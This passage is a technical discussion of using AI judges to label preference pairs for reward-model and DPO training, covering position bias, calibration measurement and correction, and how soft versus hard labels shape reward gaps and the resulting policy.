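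Position bias may matter less for totals over many comparisons than for the individual labels that a preference model trains on. *AgentLens* (2026) used AI reviews to compare a strong coding agent with a weaker one, and all five of its overall measures favored the same agent after the order was swapped.

### When an average hides a contradiction

Suppose the labeler gives response X a 0.97 probability of being better when X is shown first and 0.03 when it is shown second. The average is 0.5, whether we average the probabilities or the log-odds. Another pair might get 0.5 in both orders because the responses are about equally good. Both pairs end up with the same label, but the first pair's label is an average of two confident judgments that contradict each other.

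A label of 0.5 trains the preference model to give both responses the same score. That is right for a near tie, but if the labeler was choosing only by position, one response may be much better than the other. If the pair were dropped instead, the preference model could still learn the difference from other comparisons.

Zarei and colleagues checked whether pairs with reversed verdicts were unusually similar by comparing numerical representations of the summaries' text. The average similarity was 0.876 for those pairs and 0.868 for the rest, a negligible difference. All the pairs were close paraphrases, and the researchers suggest that judges fall back on position when they struggle to tell the responses apart. However, text similarity is only a rough proxy for similar quality, since one wrong fact can ruin a summary without changing much of its wording.

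*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated research ideas, treats a comparison as one the judge cannot resolve when swapping the order reverses the judge's preference. It reports these cases separately because averaging the two orders would hide the reversal. A developer can preserve this information by storing both probabilities along with their average, and can then drop pairs whose probabilities differ widely or send them to another labeler.

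However, filtering has the drawback of changing the mix of pairs. *Who Judges Matters* measured how much judges favor responses from particular families of models, and found a preference about three times as large when the analysis kept only pairs with consistent verdicts. Part of that increase may come from removing verdicts that merely followed position and so diluted the preference, but the consistent pairs are also likely to be those with the clearest differences between responses.

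Letting the judge declare a tie does not reliably fix order bias. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to the same question, the verdicts from the two orders disagreed more often in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini reversed its choice on 12.8 percent of pairs, down from 27.1 percent, but on another 26.4 percent it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", but offering the option changed its other choices, and its disagreement in that layout rose from 53.2 to 69.8 percent.

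### Combining before or after picking a winner

Contradictory verdicts can still be informative if one is stronger than the other, which is why averaging first helped Llama-3.1-8B in the two-way test. Wang and colleagues found a larger gain on RewardBench when they let the model reason and declare ties. Accuracy was 56.7 percent when they chose the most probable verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1 percent when they averaged the two orders before choosing a verdict.

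Accuracy rose, but so did squared error, from 0.240 to 0.265. Both can rise because of how ties are scored. If the labeler picks a different winner in each order, combining the results afterwards gives a tie, which scores half a point for accuracy and has a squared error of 0.25. Combining first forces a choice. If that choice is right with probability a, the expected accuracy is a and the expected squared error is 1 - a, so both are higher than for a tie when a is between 0.5 and 0.75. The Llama results are roughly what we would expect if the two orders gave different winners on three-quarters of the pairs and the forced choice was right on about 72 percent of those.

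A soft label avoids most of this trade-off because it does not turn a slight lead into a certain win. When Wang and colleagues averaged the two orders first and kept a graded prediction, Llama's accuracy was 73.2 percent and its squared error was 0.222. Making a graded prediction for each order and then averaging gave the same accuracy and a lower squared error, 0.207. The timing of the averaging matters much more when a developer rounds each answer to a winner.

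### Using the average to decide which labels to trust

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, turn the average probability into a measure of uncertainty. They ask the judge in both orders, average X's two probabilities to get p, and calculate the entropy of the result:

uncertainty = -[ p · ln p + (1 - p) · ln(1 - p) ]

Badshah and colleagues call this quantity bidirectional preference entropy. It is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.69, and falls to 0.20 at p = 0.95. The example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 has an entropy of 0.67, the same as a pair that gets 0.6 in both orders. The measure penalizes position bias only through the average and, as they note, does not measure the bias directly. That is enough for deciding whether to accept a verdict, since a near tie and a contradiction are both reasons for caution.

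They tested it on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MT-Bench was 24 percentage points with one order and 14 with the average of both orders. Counting only whether the two orders agreed gave a gap of 19 points. Part of the improvement comes simply from pulling contradictory answers toward 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. But the averaged probability was also better than the probability from one order at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones.

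SCOPE then uses human-labeled pairs to set an uncertainty cutoff, and accepts only verdicts below it. For a target error rate of 10 percent, each accepted error adds 0.9 to a running total and each accepted correct verdict subtracts 0.1. SCOPE picks the highest cutoff at which the total is -1 or lower, which allows at most nine errors in 100 accepted verdicts. Requiring -1 rather than 0 guarantees that the expected error rate on new verdicts stays within the target, provided the new pairs come from the same kind of data as the labeled ones.

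On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 26.9 percent of all pairs. SCOPE accepted 24.6 percent of the model's verdicts, and 9.7 percent of those were wrong. It accepted 54.3 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts, with an error rate of 9.8 percent. To keep the error rate about that low on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety comparisons, SCOPE could accept only 13.9 percent of verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B and 20 percent from the 14-billion-parameter version. A developer who used either judge for harmlessness labels would therefore have to discard at least four-fifths of the labels.

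## What makes a preference label calibrated

A labeler is calibrated if the outcomes it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Calibration cannot be judged from a single label, because three in ten predictions made at 0.7 should turn out wrong. It also depends on which pairs are being labeled, so a labeler may be calibrated on summaries but not on safety questions.

### Measuring calibration

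To test a labeler, a developer takes pairs whose better response is known, sorts the labels into bins, and compares the average label in each bin with the known results. The table shows this test for 100 invented pairs. Confidence in the table is the probability the labeler gives to the response it favors, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1.

| Confidence | Pairs | Average confidence | Favored response was better | Gap |
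|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 11 (55%) | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 (60%) | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0.96 | 38 (76%) | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = (20 · 0 + 30 · 0.10 + 50 · 0.20) / 100 = 0.13

This labeler is overconfident. Its average confidence is 0.80, but it picks the better response in only 67 of the 100 pairs.

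The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and it needs no bins. Lower is better, and a labeler that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. If all the labels in a bin equal its average confidence c, and a share s of them are right, the bin's score is s(1 - s) + (c - s)². The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if the labels were perfectly calibrated, and the second is the penalty for miscalibration. The score for the whole table is 0.236, of which 0.023 is due to miscalibration.

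A labeler can be accurate but badly calibrated. If it picks the better response 90 percent of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.6, its ECE is 0.30. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse case, a system that guesses at random on two-way questions, always reports 50 percent confidence, and has a perfect ECE. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two more usefully, giving the accurate labeler 0.18 and the guesser 0.25.

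The same weakness in ECE appears in real data. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B classify texts from four datasets. The model's token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.283. Random confidences had a lower average ECE, 0.223, even though they carried no information about which answers were right.

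Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, a small model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five, yet its ECE over 1,065 items was 0.073, which looks acceptable. When they averaged the ECEs for each group of questions, the result was 0.143. A feedback model that was overconfident under one principle and underconfident under another could look calibrated in the same way.

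Small samples can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, because chance alone produces gaps between its confidence and its accuracy. In Khan and Misri's simulations, a perfectly calibrated model could show an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.05 on a group of 681 items and 0.20 on a group of 25.

### What the label is a probability of

A calibration test compares labels with an outcome, but there is more than one possible outcome for preferences. The label p might be the probability that an expert would call A better, or the share of people who would prefer A. Some developers may also want p to express how much better A is, with 0.5 for equal quality and values near 1 for a large difference. The invented pairs below show how much these values can differ.

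| Pair | Chance an expert prefers A | People who prefer A | How much better A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical essay outlines, except that B misspells "Rome" in its title | 99% | 97% | Barely |
| Two answers about a medicine, where B recommends a dangerous dose in a warmer and more fluent style | 99% | 50% | Enormously |
| Two replies to a request for a joke about religion, where A tells a mild one and B declines | Depends on the expert | 50% | People disagree |

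A label of 0.97 for the misspelled title accurately predicts what people would choose, but greatly overstates how much the difference matters. A labeler that predicts public opinion perfectly would give the medicine pair 0.5, and the preference model would learn nothing from it about the dangerous dose. The joke has no expert verdict to predict until the developer decides whose judgment, or which principle, should count.

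Constitutional AI prompts the labeler to choose the better response under a principle, so the labels are closest to a forecast of an expert's verdict. The cross-entropy loss treats p as how often A would win, which suits a forecast of either an expert's choice or the public's. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts that frequency into a difference in reward, assuming that judges disagree more when two responses are closer in quality. The misspelled title doesn't fit that assumption, because the difference in quality is tiny but nearly everyone sees it.

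Even a label meant as a share of people is ambiguous. A label of 0.6 could mean that 60 percent of people prefer A, or that the labeler is 60 percent sure that everyone does. Both predict the choice of one randomly chosen person equally well, so a test needs several votes per pair to distinguish them.

Whether a labeler passes a calibration test can depend on which outcome the test uses. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) considers a model that predicts the distribution of human opinion perfectly. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer B in every pair, and the model gives B a probability of 0.7 each time. If the test treats the majority's choice as the right answer, B is right every time, and the labels look underconfident by 30 points. The model could pass only by giving B a probability of 1, which would misstate what people think. If the test instead uses the vote of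 one randomly chosen person for each pair, the gap disappears.

For the same reason, the majority's vote share is a poor estimate of the probability that the majority is right. Suppose each of eleven annotators is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, and seven choose B. The vote share for B is 0.64, but the probability that B is right is 0.93 if both answers were equally likely beforehand. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of underconfidence across 39 human-labeled datasets. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each annotator's reliability and weights the votes accordingly, tended to be overconfident.

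In one dataset, annotators judged whether the second text in each of 800 pairs follows from the first. The vote shares of ten people per pair had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.9 percent, compared with 1.5 percent when language models voted instead. One possible reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

The usual calibration test applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, so it can't test whether a label reflects how much better A is than B. A developer who wants labels to carry that information has to collect ratings of preference strength and compare the labels with them.

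### The argument of 2022

Bai and colleagues expected calibrated labels because of the work by Kadavath and colleagues on multiple-choice questions. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Language models give calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options.
2. A comparison of responses (A) and (B) is such a question.
3. The labels are therefore calibrated.

The evidence for the first premise is good, within limits. Kadavath and colleagues tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on every multiple-choice task in BIG-bench and on several other tests. In the lettered format, calibration improved with model size and with worked examples. The largest models stayed well calibrated even on LogiQA, which has hard logic questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Accuracy and calibration showed no clear relation across the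 BIG-bench tasks, so a model could be calibrated on a task it did badly at. That is encouraging for preferences, where even good labelers are often wrong.

The first premise does not extend to models tuned with human feedback. Pretraining teaches a model to match how often each continuation occurs in text. Reinforcement learning pushes probability toward whatever earns the most reward, which tends to make the model more confident than its accuracy warrants. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model trained this way to be helpful and harmless and found it very miscalibrated. Dividing its log-odds by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. On a two-way question, this changes a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and 0.9 to 0.71.

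The first premise covers the labels that Bai and colleagues collected without reasoning, because those came from a pretrained model. It does not cover the labels they collected after reasoning, which came from a model tuned to be helpful, or labels from Lee and colleagues' labeler and the many other tuned models that developers now use as judges.

The second premise is weaker. An exam question has one right answer, while the answer to a preference question depends on a principle that people may apply differently. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish between the truth and what humans say. The two mostly coincide for exam questions, but for the medicine pair the label would be 0.99 or 0.5 depending on which of them it is meant to match.

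Preference questions also differ from most exams in that a person may not have written the options. In constitutional AI, a language model wrote both responses. Kadavath and colleagues found that models have more trouble judging model-written answers when the writer is as capable as the judge. When models were asked whether their own answers to factual questions were true, their probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50 percent without worked examples. Examples helped a good deal. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

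Bai and colleagues also tested the conclusion directly by plotting their 52-billion-parameter model's labels against the right answers to comparison questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They judged the probabilities "reasonably well-calibrated". Anthropic's researchers had written 221 such questions for earlier work, but models could already answer well over 90 percent of them correctly, so they wrote 217 harder ones for constitutional AI. Most of the new questions concern subtle harms, and in some the right choice is a harmless and helpful answer over an evasive one.

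This plot is the best evidence that the original labels were calibrated, since it uses the same question format on the same kind of judgment. But it is not very precise. Even with all 438 questions split equally into ten bins, each bin would hold about 44, and the share of correct answers in a bin near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Anthropic's researchers also wrote each pair so that one response was, in their judgment, better. The plot therefore measures how well the labels predict those researchers' judgments, on pairs that probably differ more clearly than two responses sampled from the same model.

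Bai and colleagues suspected that calibration was also why soft labels trained a better model than hard ones. This is doubtful, because moderate labels may help even if they aren't calibrated. The models also improved when Bai and colleagues clamped the labels given after reasoning to between 40 and 60 percent, and those labels can't be calibrated if the labeler is right much more than 60 percent of the time.

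### Token probabilities and stated probabilities

A developer can also get a probability by asking the model to write one as a number, instead of reading the probability of a letter. Landesberg compared the two methods in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (March 2026), using 490 pairs of chatbot responses. For the stated probability, Landesberg asked the model how likely response A was to be better than response B and requested only a number between 0 and 1. For the token probability, Landesberg normalized the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". The table gives the average probability for A in each bin, followed by how often A was better according to reference scores.

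| Probability for A | Stated: average | Stated: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The mean gap was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. When the token probability for A was about 0.98, A was better only 61 percent of the time. Landesberg argues that a model asked to write only "A" or "B" gives one letter a very high probability, even when that choice is wrong, while asking for a number makes it account for its uncertainty.

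These means weight all five bins equally, regardless of how many pairs each holds. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so a weighted ECE would probably be somewhat worse for the token method. Response A won less often when its stated probability was near 0.69 than when it was near 0.43. With so few pairs, this may be noise, but the middle of the stated scale was still of little use in this test.

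In earlier work on factual questions, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues) found a similar result. When ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated a probability for an answer, it was usually better calibrated than the probability estimated by sampling ten answers per question. Using stated probabilities often cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by about half. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, the ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.068, and to 0.050 when the prompt asked for two guesses with a probability for each.

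In other tests, token probabilities were better calibrated. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated and token probabilities from seven models on exam questions in African languages. Stated probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two were about equal.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, help explain why such comparisons conflict. They took answers that five open models had already given to questions from four datasets and measured each answer's token probability, changing only the text before it. The token scores averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which also asked for a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether the token scores or the stated probabilities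 had the lower ECE. Averaged over all 20, the stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.43, worse than the token scores' ECE of about 0.31 in either context.

Most of Kim and Kang's questions called for a short written answer, and a letter leaves less room for such swings. Still, Landesberg also used different prompts for the two methods, so their wording may explain part of the difference between 0.12 and 0.27. A developer cannot assume either method is better calibrated without testing both with the prompt that will produce the labels.

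Stated probabilities are also coarse. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on one set of movie reviews, and stated exactly 95 percent more than half the time. They got a finer scale by averaging over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model about to write "95" gives the first digit a 70 percent chance of being 9 and a 30 percent chance of being 8, the tens contribute 87 instead of 90. This produced at least 630 distinct values on each dataset, but the ECE only fell from 0.235 to 0.234.

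Changing how confidence is measured does not fix a judge that is overconfident under every method. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs each contain one correct and one subtly incorrect response. GPT-4o's ECE was 39 percent with stated confidence, 47 percent when it was asked ten times and its answers were counted, and 45 percent with token probabilities. The strongest judges were much better calibrated. Qwen3-235B, for example, was right on 77 percent of pairs and had an ECE of 12 percent with stated confidence.

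The worst figures probably exaggerate the problem. Mistral-Nemo had an ECE of 74 percent, but its accuracy was 20 percent on a choice between two responses, where random guessing would give 50 percent. The scoring probably counted some unusable or inconsistent answers as errors, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Correcting the labels

With some pairs whose better response is known, a developer can fit a formula that turns each label p into a corrected label q. Three common formulas differ in how many numbers they fit:

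Temperature: log-odds of q = (log-odds of p) / T

Platt: log-odds of q = a · (log-odds of p) + c

Beta: log-odds of q = a · ln p - b · ln(1 - p) + c

For each method, the developer usually picks the parameters that give the lowest cross-entropy loss on the known pairs. A temperature above 1 moves every label toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves it away. Platt scaling adds a shift c to all the log-odds. Beta calibration also allows different slopes near 0 and near 1, so it can correct a labeler that is overconfident when it favors A but not when it favors B. It reduces to Platt scaling when the two slopes, a and b, are equal.

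For Landesberg's token probabilities, a temperature of about 8.7 is needed to turn 0.98 into 0.61. But that temperature also turns 0.03 into 0.40, and A actually won 31 percent of those pairs. Platt scaling, which adds a shift c, matches both ends with a = 0.17 and c = -0.21. The negative shift means the judge overrated whichever response was called A, as a judge with position bias toward the first response would.

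A developer who has already averaged each label over both response orders needs only temperature scaling. Which response is called A is then arbitrary, so swapping the names must change a corrected label from q to 1 - q. Platt scaling meets this requirement only when c is zero, and beta calibration only when c is zero and its two slopes are equal. Under those conditions, both methods reduce to temperature scaling.

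More flexible methods need more labeled data. In Khan and Misri's test, temperature scaling came close to its best performance with 10 labeled items per group of questions, and Platt scaling needed about 20. Histogram calibration, which replaces each label with the share of correct answers in its bin, needed about 40, and isotonic calibration, which can fit any rising curve, needed about 80. With 320 items per group, Platt scaling did best. These figures come from synthetic classification questions that another AI model wrote and labeled, so they are only a rough guide for preferences.

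*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports that the loss from beta calibration drops sharply at around 30 labeled pairs. The paper corrects the combined votes of panels of 38 to 174 judges, and its results are hard to apply to a single labeler. On JudgeBench, the full panel was right on 74 percent of pairs before correction, yet its loss after correction was only 0.016. If the correction had kept the panel's winner on every pair, each wrong pair would have had a loss of at least 0.69, and the average loss would have been at least 0.18. The correction must therefore have changed many winners, which suggests that the answer in one position was right far more often than the answer in the other. Randomizing the order of the answers in each pair would remove this imbalance.

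The same correction may not suit every kind of question. Using a single temperature for all of Laya's answers raised its overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because some groups of questions needed sharper probabilities and others softer ones. Using a separate temperature for each group lowered the average of the groups' errors from 0.143 to 0.073. *Who can we trust?* (2026) tests a similar approach for preference labels, using human judgments to fit a separate temperature for each judge on each aspect of quality.

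The labeled data should also resemble the pairs that need correcting. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a temperature for the chat model Llama-2-7b on general conversations and tested it on exam questions. The ECE fell only from 0.298 to 0.270. A small added network, trained on the same conversations with a different loss, chose a temperature for each token and lowered the ECE to 0.125.

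None of these formulas gives a labeler new information. Landesberg proves that, for judges' scores, a correction that always rises with the original score does not change the ranking. A temperature also does not change which response a label favors. If labels of 0.98 are right 61 percent of the time, calibration changes them to 0.61, which correctly reflects how little the judge knew about those pairs.

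Checking a correction takes more data than fitting one. To measure the share of right answers near a label of 0.7 with a standard error of 5 percentage points, a developer needs 84 pairs in that bin alone, none of them used for fitting. For harmlessness, this means collecting some of the human judgments that constitutional AI was designed to avoid, although a few hundred would be a small number compared with its 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons.

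## How the label sets the size of the reward

The label p tells the preference model which response should score higher and also by how much. Write g for the reward gap, r_A - r_B. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to g is

dL/dg = -p · (1 - σ(g)) + (1 - p) · σ(g) = σ(g) - p

The slope of the loss is negative while the predicted probability σ(g) is below p and positive once it passes p, so training widens the gap g in the first case and narrows it in the second. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(g) = p, which happens when g equals the log-odds of p.

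| Label p | Odds, p / (1 - p) | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 1 | infinite | unbounded |

With a hard label, p is 1 and the slope is σ(g) - 1, which is negative at every gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The slope shrinks in magnitude from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.01 at a gap of 4.6, and training stops after a limited number of steps, so gaps stay finite in practice. Their size depends on how long training runs and how easily the network can tell the responses apart, not on the label.

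The gap changes fastest when the label is near 0 or 1. Raising a label from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 points, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. Overconfidence therefore distorts the gap most at these extremes. Landesberg's token probabilities near 0.98 were right 61 percent of the time. Used as labels, they would give a gap of about 3.9 points, while a label of 0.61 would give 0.45.

A preference model cannot fit every pair separately, since it also has to score new responses. If it cannot distinguish a pair labeled 0.99 from one labeled 0.5, its best prediction for both is the average label, 0.745, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.07. Averaging the two pairs' gaps would give 2.30. Extreme labels therefore have less influence when similar pairs have moderate labels, and the most influence when the labeler is confident about every pair of some type.

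### From the reward gap to the policy

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a known best solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point. For a given prompt, the best policy π* gives a response y the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z and leaves only the reward gap:

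π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · e^((r_A - r_B)/β)

If the gap equals the log-odds of p, the last factor is (p / (1 - p))^(1/β). Training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by that amount.

| Label p | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 16 | 1 million |
| 0.9 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9,801 | 9 × 10^19 |

If the starting policy is three times as likely to write the Roman outline without numbered sections (A) as the other one (B), it writes B in 25 percent of the cases where it writes one of the two. With β at 0.5, a label of 0.7 for B multiplies B's odds by 5.4, which raises that share to 64 percent. A label of 0.99 raises it to 99.97 percent. A label of 0.6 raises it to only 43 percent, so the policy still writes A more often, even though the label favors B.

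The formula fails with a hard label. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if people always prefer A, the gap is infinite and the best policy never writes B, whatever the value of β. The penalty meant to keep the policy near its starting point therefore has no effect on that pair. Scarce data can cause the same problem, because even if people prefer A only 80 percent of the time, a few judgments may all favor A. Most preference datasets have just one hard label per pair, so the judgments on each pair are always unanimous.

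Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that, in practice, the preference model underfits hard labels, so it never reaches the infinite reward gaps that would minimize its loss. They consider this underfitting crucial to keeping the policy close to its starting point.

A very small β weakens the penalty almost as much as a hard label does. At β = 0.001, the value in Anthropic's runs, a label of 0.6 would multiply the odds by about 10^176 at the optimum. Even a slight preference would practically eliminate the other response, so the size of the label mainly affects how fast the policy moves and how one consideration weighs against another.

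### When the scale does not matter

Only the ratio of reward to β appears in the formula for the best policy, so halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling β. If the preference model fits the labels exactly, temperature scaling, which divides the labels' log-odds by T, has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by T. A developer who tunes β by looking at the finished policy may therefore have already compensated for a uniformly overconfident labeler.

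The scale of the rewards also stops mattering when the developer normalizes them, as many reinforcement learning methods do by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting a constant never matters, because the policy depends only on differences. Dividing by one standard deviation for a whole batch removes the common scale but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps. Some methods normalize separately for each prompt, which also removes differences in scale between prompts. With two responses per prompt, the scores become +1 and -1 whether the original gap was 0.2 or 4.6. The policy then receives an equally strong signal from a near tie and a clear win, so the labels' information about which prompts have clear winners is lost. If a developer uses the preference model only to pick the best of several responses, rescaling the scores doesn't change the choice.

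Adjusting β doesn't help when only some of the labels change. Bai and colleagues trained one preference model on hard human labels for helpfulness and soft AI labels for harmlessness. For a risky request, one response might give a detailed answer and the other might decline and explain why. Suppose the helpfulness data gives the detailed answer a lead of 1.5 points, the AI labels give the refusal a probability of 0.9 of being less harmful, and the two effects simply add up. The refusal then scores 0.7 points higher. If the AI labels were 0.8 instead, the detailed answer would score 0.1 points higher. Changing β would not put the refusal back ahead, because it rescales both effects together.

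Rounding also makes a change that adjusting β cannot undo. It turns labels of 0.6 and 0.99 into the same label, so close pairs gain proportionally far more than clear ones.

### Soft and hard labels in constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues got "much better results" from soft labels than from hard ones when the feedback model answered without reasoning. They publish no figures for this and list it among strategies that seemed to help qualitatively. They don't specify whether the improvement was in harmlessness, helpfulness or the variety of responses.

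If calibration is the reason, as they suspect, a pair labeled 0.6 should have a reward gap of 0.41 because the feedback model is right about such pairs 60 percent of the time. Hard labels would then fail because they give every pair the same unbounded gap.

Label smoothing could explain the same result. It replaces every hard label with a softer one, such as 0.9 for the winner and 0.1 for the loser. The target gap is then 2.20 for every pair, clear or close, so the labels carry no information about confidence, but they still prevent unbounded gaps. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) cites earlier work that trained a reward model for RLHF this way and got better results on noisy data than with hard labels. Calibration cannot explain that improvement, because every pair had the same label strength.

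Soft labels may help even if they are miscalibrated, because they are lower for close pairs than for clear ones. A feedback model that always gives 0.9 when it should give 0.7, and 0.7 when it should give 0.6, still ranks the pairs correctly by how clear the preference is.

Mixing human and AI labels further complicates the comparison. A single feedback model is fairly consistent, so a preference model can fit its hard labels with large gaps between scores. Crowdworkers disagree more, which keeps the gaps for helpfulness small. Hard AI labels would therefore probably have given harmlessness too much weight, and softening them by any method would have restored some balance.

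Two further training runs could separate these explanations. In the first, the developer would shuffle the confidences among pairs but keep each pair's winner. If the result was as good as with the original soft labels, smoothing would be enough to explain the benefit. In the second, the developer would distort the confidences but keep their order and average size. If quality dropped, that would be evidence for calibration. Bai and colleagues report neither test, so their result supports soft labels over hard ones but doesn't show that calibration was the reason.

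### Training the policy directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips both the preference model and reinforcement learning. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the reward is expressed through the policy's own probabilities:

r(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β · ln Z

The unknown Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The reward gap is then β · u, where u is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of writing A rather than B. DPO puts this gap into the usual cross-entropy loss and trains the policy directly to reduce that loss. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard reinforcement learning on sentiment, summaries and dialogue.

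The original version uses hard labels, but the loss accepts any p:

L = -[ p · ln σ(β · u) + (1 - p) · ln σ(-β · u) ]

The loss is again lowest where the gap β · u equals the log-odds of p. The odds of A over B are therefore multiplied by (p / (1 - p))^(1/β), as in the two-stage method. The library behind PyTorch's *DPOLoss* uses a β of 0.1 and no label smoothing by default.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO matches RLHF only if the best RLHF policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Otherwise DPO improves the preferred response relative to the starting policy but may not make it the more likely one. The Roman example with a label of 0.6 fails this condition because the best policy still writes the worse outline more often, and small labels make such cases more common.

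DPO is also more vulnerable to hard labels, because it has no separate preference model whose underfitting would limit the gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses the probability in place of its log-odds. In the version for soft labels, the target for u is (2p - 1) / (2β). With β at 0.5, a hard label multiplies the odds by 2.7 instead of infinity, and a label of 0.6 multiplies them by 1.2. The drawback is that labels of 0.9 and 0.99 have almost the same effect.

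*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) brings back an explicit reward model and trains the policy to match the reward gaps it assigns between responses, which are finite. This did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) instead requires a wider gap when one response is much better than the other, such as when the other contains toxic content. The offset represents how much better a response is, while p in the ordinary loss is how often it would win.

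### A fixed flip rate

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing to DPO. It assumes that a fixed share ε of the hard labels is wrong and replaces each label of 1 with 1 - ε. With ε at 0.1, every pair has a target reward gap of 2.20.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that smoothing does not undo the errors. Suppose A should win 80 percent of the time, but one label in ten is flipped at random. A then wins 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 74 percent of the recorded comparisons. Smoothing moves the average label further toward the middle, to 0.69, and the reward gap falls to 0.81 instead of the correct 1.39.

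Their own version, robust DPO, moves the labels the other way. The winner's label becomes (1 - ε) / (1 - 2ε), which is 1.125 when ε is 0.1, and the loser's becomes -0.125. These are not probabilities, but the loss still works with them, and on average they cancel the flips: 0.74 · 1.125 - 0.26 · 0.125 = 0.80. The guaranteed limit on the policy's error grows by a factor of 1 / (1 - 2ε), which is 1.25 when 10 percent of labels are flipped and 5 when 40 percent are. Robust DPO beat both ordinary and conservative DPO in experiments that added artificial flips to movie-review sentiment data and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

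An AI labeler's mistakes are usually systematic. A labeler biased toward longer answers will make the same mistake on every similar pair, and a single flip rate ε can't describe that pattern. Chowdhury and colleagues assume the flip rate is known in their proofs, but in practice they tune it on held-out data.

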